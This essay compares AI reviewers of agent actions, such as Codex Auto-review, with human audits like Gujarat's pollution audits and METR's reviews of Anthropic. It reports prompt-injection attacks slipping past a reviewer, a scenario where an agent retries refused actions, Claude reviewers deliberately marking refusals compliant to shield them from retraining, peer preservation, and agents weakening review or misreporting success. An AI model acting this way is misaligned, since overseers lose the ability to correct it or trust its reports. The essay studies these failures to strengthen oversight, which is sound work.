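| Measure | Result | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Requests approved | 99.1% | OpenAI's own Codex sessions, March 2026 |
| Overeager actions refused | 90.3% | Synthetic cases |
| Actions prompted by planted instructions refused | 99.3% | Synthetic cases |

"Overeager" actions include sending data somewhere the user did not intend, weakening security and doing something irreversible. The reviewer missed nearly one in ten of these. Planted instructions, or prompt injections, are commands hidden in a web page or file the agent reads. The 99.3% figure covers attacks that run malicious code, expose secrets or upload data. It falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer allowed most of these missed cases because it judged them not serious enough, and that their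 own researchers often agreed.

The approval rate measures convenience rather than safety. Trębacz and colleagues compared the reviewer's decisions with requests that users had approved, so a refusal in that sample means only that the reviewer was stricter than the user. A reviewer with the same approval rate could also let through very different numbers of dangerous requests. Suppose it catches 90% of dangerous requests and refuses 900 out of every 100,000 requests. If 100 of the 100,000 are dangerous, it stops 90 and lets 10 through, and nine in ten refusals are false alarms. If 500 are dangerous, it lets 50 through, and half of its refusals are correct. Someone would have to examine a sample of real requests to know which case is closer to the truth.

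The limit on refusals matters because an agent can keep trying. If the reviewer misses 9.7% of overeager actions at random, an agent has about a 26% chance of getting one approved within three tries, and about 64% within ten. The actual chance may be lower, because Codex has instructions not to try again by another route and the reviewer may well recognise a request it has just refused. But a limit that the software enforces is a stronger safeguard than an instruction.

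OpenAI doesn't present Auto-review as a guarantee. Human and AI testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues advise against relying on it to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make its request look harmless or do the damage inside the sandbox.

For those cases, someone needs the power to stop an agent that has not asked for anything. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt it. Using this power doesn't require the agent's cooperation or a dispute about a particular action, but somebody has to notice the problem first, and the agent can still take many actions, such as sending emails, in those 35 seconds. A halt limits the damage from an action that a reviewer wrongly approved or never saw, but it can't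 replace refusing the action in advance.

### Four rules for the last word

We can compare four rules by extending the earlier example of 1,000 code changes, 100 of them faulty. The first reviewer flags 70 faulty changes and 40 sound ones, and the second reviewer and the arbiter perform as before. The extended example adds a named person who can release changes that the first reviewer has blocked. This person releases 30 of the 40 sound changes but also 7 of the 70 faulty ones.

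| Rule | Faulty changes stopped, of 100 | Sound changes held, of 900 | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer can block | 70 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Two reviewers must both approve | 80 | 70 | 2,000 |
| A third party settles disagreements | 75 | 22 | 2,080 |
| The reviewer can block, but a named person may override | 63 | 10 | up to 1,110 |

**The reviewer can block.** This is the simplest binding arrangement, and it is only as good as the reviewer. It suits actions that are easy to postpone and fixed-rule checks that rarely raise false alarms.

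Requiring two reviewers to both approve is the right rule when a wrong approval does far more harm than a delay, provided that the reviewers do not tend to miss the same problems.

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act is a rule of this kind for AI systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Police, migration, border control and asylum work is exempt where the requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law, so the rule leaves out some of the uses where a false match would do the most harm.

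Under the Act as passed in 2024, this rule was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the requirements for such high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so the date now depends on the amending law.

The important word in the article is "separately". In the Mayfield case, the FBI's verifier already knew the first examiner's conclusion. The Act does not explicitly require the second person to be unaware of the first one's answer. Even if the two never speak to each other, both will know that the computer has proposed a match, so they start from the same suggestion.

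**A third party settles disagreements.** This needs a second review of everything and an arbiter good enough to be worth consulting. ScreenTrustCAD suggests also hiding from the arbiter whether a colleague or a machine raised the objection, so that the arbiter has less reason to defer to either.

**A named person may override on the record.** This is cheap because the person looks only at blocked work. But an override can only release work. It never catches any of the 30 faulty changes that the reviewer missed, and it always loses some of those the reviewer caught:

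faulty changes stopped = reviewer's catch rate × (1 − share of correct blocks overridden)

If the reviewer catches 70% of faulty changes and a person overrides one in ten of its correct blocks, 63% of faulty changes stay blocked. If the person overrode half of the correct blocks, the figure would be 35%. In the example, overriding lets through 30 sound changes and 7 faulty ones, so the power to override is worth having only if a faulty change does less than about 4.3 times as much harm as holding up a sound one.

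Recording each override keeps this rule from turning the reviewer's verdict back into advice. The record should name the person who overruled the reviewer and give the finding, the version of the work and the evidence for thinking the reviewer was wrong. Each override should cover one action once, as in Codex. Standing permission to ignore a whole type of finding changes the policy, so whoever is responsible for the policy should decide whether to grant it.

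What the named person wants also matters. In Codex, that person is the user, who is separate from the agent but also wants the job finished. Letting the user overrule the reviewer is reasonable when only the user's own files are at risk, but much less so when the action could expose customers' data.

### Delay, habit and final errors

Binding verdicts are usually criticised for slowing everything down, but the delay depends mainly on how many cases reach the person who decides. In the London study, replacing the second reader with an AI raised the number of arbitrations by 53%. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, the number more than doubled. Warren and colleagues still estimate that total reading time would fall by 40%, even if each arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, because the AI does so many of the initial readings.

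The threshold for raising a flag also makes a large difference to the workload. In GEMINI, a British trial, an AI flagged 1,345 mammograms for an additional look. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that readers recalled 55 of the women, 11 of whom had cancer. A stricter threshold would have produced 896 flags and still found 10 of the 11 cancers. A team whose arbiters cannot keep up should therefore reconsider the threshold before taking away their power to decide.

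Approval by habit is harder to deal with, because a tired person's approvals look the same as a careful person's. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of its own users had let Codex run any command beginning with "python" without asking, which removes most of the protection because a Python program can do almost anything. These users worked at an AI company and presumably understood the risk, but they had had enough of the interruptions. An AI reviewer does not get tired, so it can handle the routine requests. People are then left with three questions instead of 720, which probably also improves their answers.

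Arbiters can also get into the habit of dismissing objections. In the London study, 93% of the arbitrated cases involved no cancer, so an arbiter who dismissed them all would have been right 93% of the time. GEMINI's readers dealt with about 90% of the extra flags at least as fast as a routine mammogram. The researchers take this as a sign that senior readers can assess the AI's opinion critically and override it quickly. They may be right, since the readers dismissed over half of the flags after comparing the images with earlier ones, but readers who had stopped taking the AI seriously would also be fast.

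The last objection is that whoever decides will sometimes be wrong, and nobody will correct the error. Adding another level of appeal only moves the problem to the next person. It is more useful to decide which errors should be open to appeal. Under Auto-review, a wrong refusal can reach the user, who may override it, but a wrong approval reaches nobody because the action runs. Breast screening has the same gap on a larger scale. In Norway, 81% of the cancers diagnosed within two years of a screening that missed them were in women whom both readers had cleared, so nobody discussed their cases at a meeting.

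Changing who settles disputes would not have helped those women, because there was no dispute. Someone has to recheck work that everyone approved. Codex lets companies export a log of its approval decisions, so an auditor can sample them after the actions have run.

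## Who appoints, pays and instructs the reviewer

An auditor who rechecks approved work may have their own reasons to approve it again. In most audit markets, the company under audit chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. The strongest evidence on how much this matters comes from a two-year trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). In the trial, run with the state's pollution regulator, half the factories could no longer choose or pay their auditors.

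### How factories bought a clean report

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. Under the ordinary system, the factory hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent their report to the factory and the regulator.

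On paper, the auditors had good reason to be honest. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. It could also close a polluting factory or cut off its electricity. About 10% of the factories in the trial had lost a utility connection at least once in the year before the trial began.

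Audit prices were suspiciously low. Factories that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000. Auditors and factories both said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200. At that price, an auditor could hardly have taken all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it barely looked at them.

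### Four changes made together

The trial covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system with four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each factory, which had to accept the result.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
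- **Repeat measurements.** Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these factories themselves, went back unannounced to measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements got 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

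Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated the measurements at a sample of factories under the ordinary system, without warning the auditors. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, auditors had put 7% of these factories above the legal limit, while the colleges put 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements. A reading in that range makes a factory appear to obey the law without looking suspiciously clean.

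The next table shows, for eight pollutants, the share of the auditors' readings that were within the legal limit minus the share of the repeat measurements that were, in percentage points.

| Pollutants | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| All | 28.8 | 5.4 |
| Water | 27.3 | 10.7 |
| Air | 31.1 | −3.4 |

The new system removed about four fifths of the false reports of compliance. For air pollution it seems to have removed them all, but for water pollution more than a third remained.

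Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance when it was drawn at random and paid from the fund than when the factory hired it. The new system made the same auditors more truthful and did not simply attract more honest ones.

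The factories in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories. A few extremely dirty factories account for part of that difference, and capping their readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because nearly all the reductions came from the worst polluters. More accurate audit reports changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. When its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for readings less than one and a half times the limit.

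The researchers tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per factory and its benefits at $7,300, but warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. The trial also lasted only two years. Over a longer period, the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors they were checking.

### Why the four parts cannot be separated

Every factory in the new system received all the changes at once, so the trial cannot show what any one change would have done alone. The researchers had too few factories to test each change separately, and they expected some to fail on their own. An unsupervised auditor could take the higher pay without doing the work. If factories could still choose their auditors, repeat measurements would have to deter auditors who could win business by being known as lenient. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the measurements.

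In the first year of the new system, the pollution that auditors reported fell from season to season, probably because the factories were getting cleaner. When bonuses for accuracy began, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations. This is some evidence that the bonuses made auditors more truthful, but it rests on the assumption that nothing else changed at the same time.

Repeat measurements may also have improved reporting by themselves. Auditors who had recently had a client rechecked began to report more accurately at factories under the ordinary system, where they had not expected any checks. Higher pay alone probably does not explain the results, because firms that earned the higher fee at some factories still skewed their reports at others.

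### The rules for financial auditors after Enron

A reform of financial auditing affects far more money but changes the auditor's incentives less. The American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after publishing misleading accounts, and its auditor had also been earning large consulting fees from it. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act made a committee of independent directors, instead of the managers, responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor. It banned audit firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and it required the partner in charge of an audit to hand over to another partner after five years. It also set up a separate body to oversee, investigate and fine audit firms.

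The company still chooses and pays its auditor, although different people within the company now do so. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, argued that companies should have to change audit firms regularly, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not require it. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform anywhere, including Sarbanes-Oxley, that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

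The Act's effect on audits is hard to measure because it applied to American public companies generally, leaving no similar group under the old rules to compare. There is a little evidence about rotation from Gujarat, where the ordinary system already required factories to change audit firms after three years, and auditors still reported far too many readings as legal. The reports might have been even worse without the rule. But rotation cannot do much about leniency if the factory also chooses the next firm, since every firm then benefits from being known as lenient.

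Research on credit ratings, which Duflo and colleagues cite, suggests that payment is a problem in finance too. One study compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because the agencies differed in other ways.

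### The same controls over an AI reviewer

Somebody chooses an AI reviewer, tells it what to look for and decides how much computation it may use. Each of these choices can weaken a review before it starts, even though the reviewer has no income or clients to lose. The comparison with human auditors is better supported for some of these choices than for others.

| What someone controls | Counterpart in a human audit | Support for the comparison |
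|---|---|---|
| Which model reviews | The factory picks its auditor | Experiments in which reviewers differed widely on the same work |
| The reviewer's instructions | The client limits what the auditor examines | Experiments in which the wording changed the verdicts |
| The reviewer's budget | The fee does not cover the measurements | Partial: tight limits have lost verdicts |
| Replacement after a rejection | The client hires another firm | Analogy |
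| Whose approval trains the reviewer | Bonuses depend on accuracy | Analogy |

Tanveer's three reviewer models rejected between 2 and 59 of the same 100 solutions, so whoever chose the model largely decided how much work would pass.

A team can choose a bad reviewer in good faith. Suppose reviewer A looks at 1,000 code changes, 100 of them faulty, and blocks 80 faulty changes and 40 sound ones. Reviewer B blocks 30 faulty changes and 10 sound ones. B delays less work and raises fewer false alarms, and a larger share of the changes it blocks are faulty (75% compared with 67%). A team that chooses by what it notices from day to day will choose B, which misses 70 of the 100 faulty changes. The team would discover this only by checking the approved changes for errors.

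One remedy is to copy Gujarat and have software draw a reviewer at random from an approved list. This stops the author from picking a lenient reviewer and makes it harder to tailor work to one model's weaknesses. Random assignment of AI reviewers appears to be untested, though. If the list includes weak models, some work will get a weak review by chance, which was not a concern in the Gujarat trial. Every model on the list therefore has to be good enough to review alone.

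**Instructions.** Telling GPT-6 Astra which kinds of false claim are common made it much better at catching them in coding agents' reports. A coding agent that writes its own reviewer's prompt could just as easily make the reviewer catch fewer. It might ask the reviewer only to confirm that the new code follows the project's style, then truthfully report that the change passed review.

The reviewer's instructions should come from somebody who does not benefit from an approval, and the coding agent should not have permission to edit them. A policy set by the company, as in Codex, protects the company when an employee is in a hurry, but it would not protect the public if the company itself were rushing.

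**Budget.** Audits in Gujarat were priced so low that some measurements were probably missing. An AI reviewer can similarly have an allowance too small for the work under review, as when a limit left many of Tanveer's reviews empty. The reviewer should have its own budget, so that the coding agent cannot use it up first, and that budget should grow with the size of the change.

A human auditor may soften a report for fear of losing the client. Replacing AI reviewers can have a similar effect, even if they don't fear replacement. If developers drop every model that blocks a popular release and keep the ones that don't, they will end up with a lenient reviewer without any model having changed its behaviour. Keeping each dropped model and its verdict on record would at least let someone else see how often developers replaced a reviewer after it blocked a release.

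Suppose developers train a reviewer by rewarding it when authors accept its comments. Acceptance is a sensible sign of usefulness, but authors also like comments that are easy to deal with, and they may dislike a correct objection that means a week of extra work. The reviewer could learn to make the easy comments and leave out the correct objections that would take a lot of work to fix. Gujarat's bonuses avoided this problem because they depended on a third party's measurements. For AI reviewers, the closest equivalent is to have somebody thoroughly recheck a random sample of reviewed work and reward the reviewer for agreeing with the results.

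Such a sample is much better at catching repeated mistakes than single ones. If each approval has a 20% chance of being rechecked, a single false approval is missed 80% of the time. If a reviewer makes ten false approvals, the chance that none is rechecked is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

### When the reviewer cares about the result

Putting a neutral party in control of the reviewer is not enough if the reviewing model has its own preference about what happens next. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested this with 18 transcripts in which Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. Some instructions concerned experiments meant to distress AI models, and others concerned mass surveillance. Each AI reviewer had to decide only whether Claude had done as instructed, so the correct verdict was always "non-compliant".

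The researchers varied one sentence of the reviewer's instructions. In the main version, they told the reviewer that developers would use transcripts marked non-compliant to train future models not to behave that way. An honest verdict would then help remove a kind of refusal the reviewer might approve of. Five Claude models gave the wrong verdict in 62% to 86% of their reviews. Some wrote in their reasoning that the reviewed model had refused, but that they would mark it compliant because of the training.

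When the sentence instead said that transcripts marked *compliant* would be used this way, the rate of wrong verdicts fell from 74% to 3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 86% to 17% for Claude Mythos Preview. The transcripts and the right answers were the same, so most of the change must be due to the stated use of the verdict.

The researchers then tried two remedies in the main version. One was a stricter definition of compliance, under which even an ethical refusal counts as non-compliant. This cut Mythos Preview's wrong verdicts to 7%, but the model then gave no usable verdict in 76% of its reviews, usually because it refused to choose. Opus 4.8 was right 92% of the time with the same definition.

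The other remedy kept the original definition and let the reviewers decline to give a verdict. The Claude models mostly declined, and none gave the correct verdict. Depending on the model, they still gave the wrong verdict in 4% to 27% of reviews, although they could easily have declined.

A reviewer seldom needs to know what its verdict will do to the author, though it often needs to know what harm the work could do. The developer should give it a narrow question and allow it to decline, and should send any declined review to another reviewer or a person. These steps are not a complete solution, because Mythos Preview was still wrong 28% of the time with no sentence about training. In the cases of this kind that the researchers inspected, the reviewers usually justified their answers by reinterpreting the question, for example by treating a refusal as obedience to some higher rule.

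The token limit also affected the measured rate of wrong verdicts. Opus 4.8 appeared to give wrong verdicts in 50% of reviews with a limit of 10,000 tokens, and in 74% with a limit of 32,000. The first figure was lower because the 10,000-token limit cut some reviews off before they reached a verdict.

Lynch and colleagues constructed these scenarios to look for failures. Models from other companies gave wrong verdicts in only 1% to 14% of reviews in the main version, but this is not a fair ranking because the researchers picked situations that Claude models tend to care about. Each reviewer also read that its own developer would use the verdicts, so the experiment cannot show whether a reviewer from another company would have less of a stake. Most code reviews raise no moral question, and the experiment gives no evidence that reviewers skew their verdicts on ordinary bug fixes.

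In a related behaviour, which researchers call *peer preservation*, a model acts to protect another model from being shut down or changed. Lynch and colleagues mention protecting another model as one motive that can lead an agent to act against a user's instructions. A reviewer with this motive might approve bad work if it expected a rejection to get the model that produced it retrained or switched off. The evidence for peer preservation also comes from constructed scenarios, so it justifies testing reviewers for this motive before trusting them with decisions about other models, but not assuming that they have it.

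### An outside reviewer who needs the company's permission

AI companies have begun to submit to outside review, but their reviewers can see only what the companies show them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One part concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's report includes a review of the misalignment assessment written by Claude, which is the company's own model and so not an outside reviewer. The company also sought a view from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

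*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's verdict, based solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or block its publication, but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after hearing from the company, but changed no conclusions.

They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and much less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

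METR had disagreed with Anthropic before. Anthropic had argued in an earlier risk report that the danger from its models automating research was very low. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this claim.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says the rules for accountants would probably disqualify some of these staff members from an audit.

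The criticism of METR's authority is hard to answer, since a company that permits a review can also end it. The criticism of its independence is harder to judge. An auditor in Gujarat's ordinary system who wrote what METR wrote would have risked losing the client, whereas METR later got more access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team would have access much like an employee's. It also said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But outsiders can't tell from published criticism what a reviewer chose to leave out, and they have no repeat measurement to compare the review with.

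A reviewer with wider access may still be unable to publish all its evidence. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it used that right.

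METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. It was able to publish that unwelcome conclusion, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

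Full independence would not entirely solve this. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same pollutant in the same chimney and compare the numbers. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to verify. Until they do, two honest reviewers with the same access could reach different verdicts, and outsiders would need to see the evidence to judge between them.

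## Measuring whether a check still works

A company that runs its own AI reviewer can test it more thoroughly than an outsider can, because it can put known errors into the work and follow what happens to each one. A review stops an error only if the reviewer gets the evidence that would reveal it, catches it, delivers the verdict whole, and then somebody acts on that verdict. The share of errors stopped is therefore a product:

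share stopped = evidence complete × error caught × verdict delivered whole × verdict acted on

Each factor is a share of the errors left after the previous step. The catch rate, for instance, includes only errors for which the reviewer had the necessary evidence.

Suppose the evidence is complete for 95% of errors, the reviewer catches 56% of those, 71% of the resulting verdicts arrive in full, and 33.6% of those lead to a change in the work. The review then stops 0.95 × 0.56 × 0.71 × 0.336, or about 13%, of all errors. The table shows what happens to 1,000 errors in this set-up and two improved ones.

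| Set-up | Evidence complete | Caught | Delivered | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 950 | 532 | 378 | 127 |
| Perfect reviewer | 950 | 950 | 675 | 227 |
| Same reviewer, full delivery, 93.5% uptake | 950 | 532 | 532 | 497 |

A perfect reviewer would raise the total only to 23%, while perfecting delivery and uptake with the same mediocre reviewer would raise it to 50%. Raising any one factor to 1 divides the total by that factor's old value, so improving the smallest factor can raise the total the most. The smallest factor in this example is uptake, and making every delivered verdict binding would by itself raise the total to 38%.

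The inputs come from different studies and only illustrate the method. The 95% is an assumption, the 56% and 71% come from two different runs of Tanveer's experiment, and the uptake figures come from the pipeline and the discussion that Yang and colleagues compared. The 56% already includes some lost reviews, so the example partly counts that loss twice. The uptake figures also count any changed answer, right or wrong. If we count only objections that led to a right answer, the review repairs about 2% of errors in the first row and 15% in the last.

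### Why the factors have to come from the same errors

Multiplying rates that were not measured in sequence can give the wrong total. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 wrong numbers in a four-agent pipeline that writes financial analysis from company filings. The first agent extracts figures, the second calculates changes and ratios, the third writes the text, and the fourth reviews it. A fixed-rule check after each of the first three agents compared the numbers with the sources.

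The three checks caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the planted errors. Multiplying the shares they missed predicts that 10.6% of errors would survive, but 16.2% did. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to numbers that changed format on the way, such as "$71.2 billion" becoming "71.2B". Their own figures suggest a bigger cause. Together the checks caught 76.9% of the errors, hardly more than the first check alone, so of the 85 errors that the first check missed, the other two caught only five. The 51.7% was a share of all the errors, and most of those were ones the first check had already caught. (Survival was lower than the 23.1% that escaped every check, presumably because later agents dropped some of the wrong numbers.)

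In another version, the same kind of check ran only after the last agent, and survival fell only from 60.7% to 58.4%. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. But no agent came after that final check to correct anything, so its last factor was zero by design. A final check that could block the report might have done much better. GPT-4o's detection rates are firmer evidence for checking early. Without access to the sources, it caught 72.0% of the errors in the first agent's output and 50.9% in the last agent's.

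### Planting errors

To measure the catch rate, a tester takes work that is known to be sound, makes a copy with one error in it, and has the reviewer judge the two versions separately. The sound version matters because a reviewer that flags everything will catch every error. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, therefore subtracts one rate from the other:

discrimination = share of faulty copies flagged − share of sound originals flagged

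Ghafouri started with 193 sound logs from AI agents handling simulated medical records and made 416 faulty copies, each with one error, such as the wrong patient, a dose ten times too high or a skipped laboratory test. Another 60 copies had harmless edits, such as reordered fields, to check that the reviewers were not just reacting to changes. Ghafouri then had six open-weight models review all the logs with different amounts of evidence. The table gives the models' average results when instructed to check each step, with discrimination in percentage points.

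| What the reviewer saw | Discrimination, error left the final answer unchanged | Discrimination, error changed the final answer | Sound logs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −1 | 0 | 54% |
| The same, plus the agent's commands | 46 | 16 | 39% |
| The same, plus the record system's replies | 81 | 68 | 7% |
| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | 81 | 59 | 6% |

With only the final answer, the reviewers flagged about half of the faulty logs and about half of the sound ones, so the catch rate alone would have given the false impression that they were detecting faults. Comparing the rows also shows how much incomplete evidence weakens a review, so the same test can measure the first factor. Seeing the agent's reasoning did not help the reviewers overall, and it made them 18 points worse at noticing misreported values, which is another reason to leave the author's explanation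 until last.

An average score can hide a reviewer's failure to catch dangerous errors. MedGemma 27B, a model with medical training, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five reviewers each caught all nine. A majority vote of the six caught only 35% of misreported values. Ghafouri also read 40 explanations that came with "safe" verdicts. Nine of them acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record, which a tester who counts only accepts and rejects would miss.

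The majority vote caught 87% of all planted errors, a fixed-rule checker caught 71%, and the two together caught 97%. This supports combining them, but it doesn't show how many false alarms the checker would add in practice, because Ghafouri selected the sound logs from those that had passed the checker.

Errors are also far more common in planted tests than in ordinary work, so precision measured on the tests does not apply to ordinary work. Ghafouri calculates that 25% of the strongest reviewer's warnings would be correct if 1% of real logs contained an error, and 63% if 5% did.

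An error planted to test a reviewer has to look as though it belongs in the surrounding material. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (2026) describes tests of models that look for malicious instructions hidden in text. When the testers pasted harmless user messages into a software tool's output, where such messages do not normally appear, one model's false alarm rate rose from 3.3% to 25.0%. With documents that suited the setting, the rate stayed at zero. Similarly, a reviewer may seem good at catching planted errors when it is only detecting clumsy editing.

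*SSCBench* (2026) tests whether agents rely on false information. It gives an agent the faulty version of a task only if the agent has already solved the clean version, since otherwise a failure might have nothing to do with the fault. Three people also check the test cases independently, and a fourth settles their disagreements.

### Faults in the work of research agents

In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the work of agents that search for information and write long reports. Their benchmark, REFLECT, has 472 pairs, each made up of an original and a copy with a planted error. The error is in the agent's reasoning in 140 pairs, its use of tools in 132, and the final report in 200. Examples include invented evidence, a search that drops one of the user's conditions, and a citation that does not support its claim. A language model inserted each error, and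 two people confirmed that it was present in the copy, absent from the original and not accompanied by other serious errors.

Fourteen models then scored each version separately. A model succeeded on a pair if it gave the original a strictly higher score. The highest success rates were 45.7% for reasoning, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for reports.

The best reviewers failed to lower their scores for about half of the faults, which is a poor result for anyone who uses such scores to decide what to release. This does not mean that they preferred the faulty work half the time, because a tie also counts as a failure. For the same reason, 50% is not the level of chance here. A reviewer that gave every piece of work the same score would get 0%, which is what Qwen3-32B got on reasoning.

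Reviewers did better when they judged one step or passage at a time. GPT-5.4 rose from 37.1% to 55.7% on the agents' reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 32.5% to 56.9% on reports. These gains overstate the practical benefit, because the researchers showed the reviewer the step they had altered. In real work nobody knows which step is faulty, and a reviewer that examines every step has many more chances to raise false alarms. Some faults, such as a report drifting off its topic, were easier to notice in the whole document, so a thorough review would probably need to examine both the individual steps and the whole.

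Ghafouri's reviewers performed much better, although they included some small models. One likely reason is that Ghafouri asked directly whether the work contained an error, while Wang and colleagues asked for a quality score. Many of the medical errors also contradicted something in the log. Results from one test with planted errors are therefore weak evidence about a different reviewer, question or kind of error. Teams should test their own reviewer with their own instructions, and repeat the test whenever the model, the instructions or the surrounding software changes.

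Such tests need to be fairly large. Tanveer's 56% comes from 48 wrong solutions, so the true rate could well be between 42% and 69%. A team needs about 300 planted errors in each round to reliably detect a drop in the catch rate from 80% to 70%.

### Tracking verdicts after the review

Measuring delivery starts with counting the reviews requested and the readable verdicts returned, with missing verdicts recorded separately. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) compares programs that check mathematical answers. One returned a verdict for 87.3% of its inputs, and all of those verdicts were correct, while two others always returned a verdict but sometimes rejected correct answers. A single error rate would not show that the first program needs a better way of reading its input while the others need better judgement. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests checking programs written by AI models, also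 separates invalid verdicts from rejections, and found that between 88.2% and 99.9% of verdicts were valid.

A recorded refusal may not mean that a reviewer rejected the work. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) describes a system that either certifies a mathematical solution or declines it. In one diagnostic run, 67 of the 88 completed cases never reached a reviewer, because an earlier component had failed to put the problem into a usable form or had turned it down. Someone who saw only the list of declined cases might have blamed a reviewer that never received them.

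The log should also record what the software did after each failure. *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) includes such a log. Of 512 cases, ten had a timeout or missing input, and the system accepted one of them. Six had a malformed verdict, and the system accepted none of them.

Between tests with planted errors, counts of a reviewer's verdicts can reveal that a check has stopped working. *An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery* (2026) describes three automatic validators that examined files in batches of 200. For each count, such as the number of files a validator rejected, the researchers defined the normal range as the one that covered 98% of 500 random batches. They falsified the results for 6 to 20 files per batch, and every falsified batch had at least one count outside its normal range. Some unaltered batches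 also had abnormal counts because their data were unusual, so an abnormal count is a reason to investigate rather than proof of a fault. This method takes little effort, but it will not expose a reviewer that has always missed the same errors.

To detect softened verdicts, someone has to compare the reviewer's original output with what the developer received, so the software has to save that output where the reviewed system cannot edit it. Some findings are lost before the reviewer produces its final review. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports that its AI system for reviewing scientific papers caught the planted error in 27% of 115 test papers, more than any rival system. The system had identified some of the errors it missed in its working log but left them out of the final review. A 2026 study of real coding sessions found that agents seriously weakened review in about 2% of cases and seriously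 misreported their success in about 2%.

Measuring the last factor requires recording whether the work changed, stayed on hold or went ahead after each delivered rejection, and who decided. Recording whether a change was complete also helps. In 87 of the 266 cases where Singh and Pawar's checks caught a wrong number, the next agent removed it but did not supply the right one.

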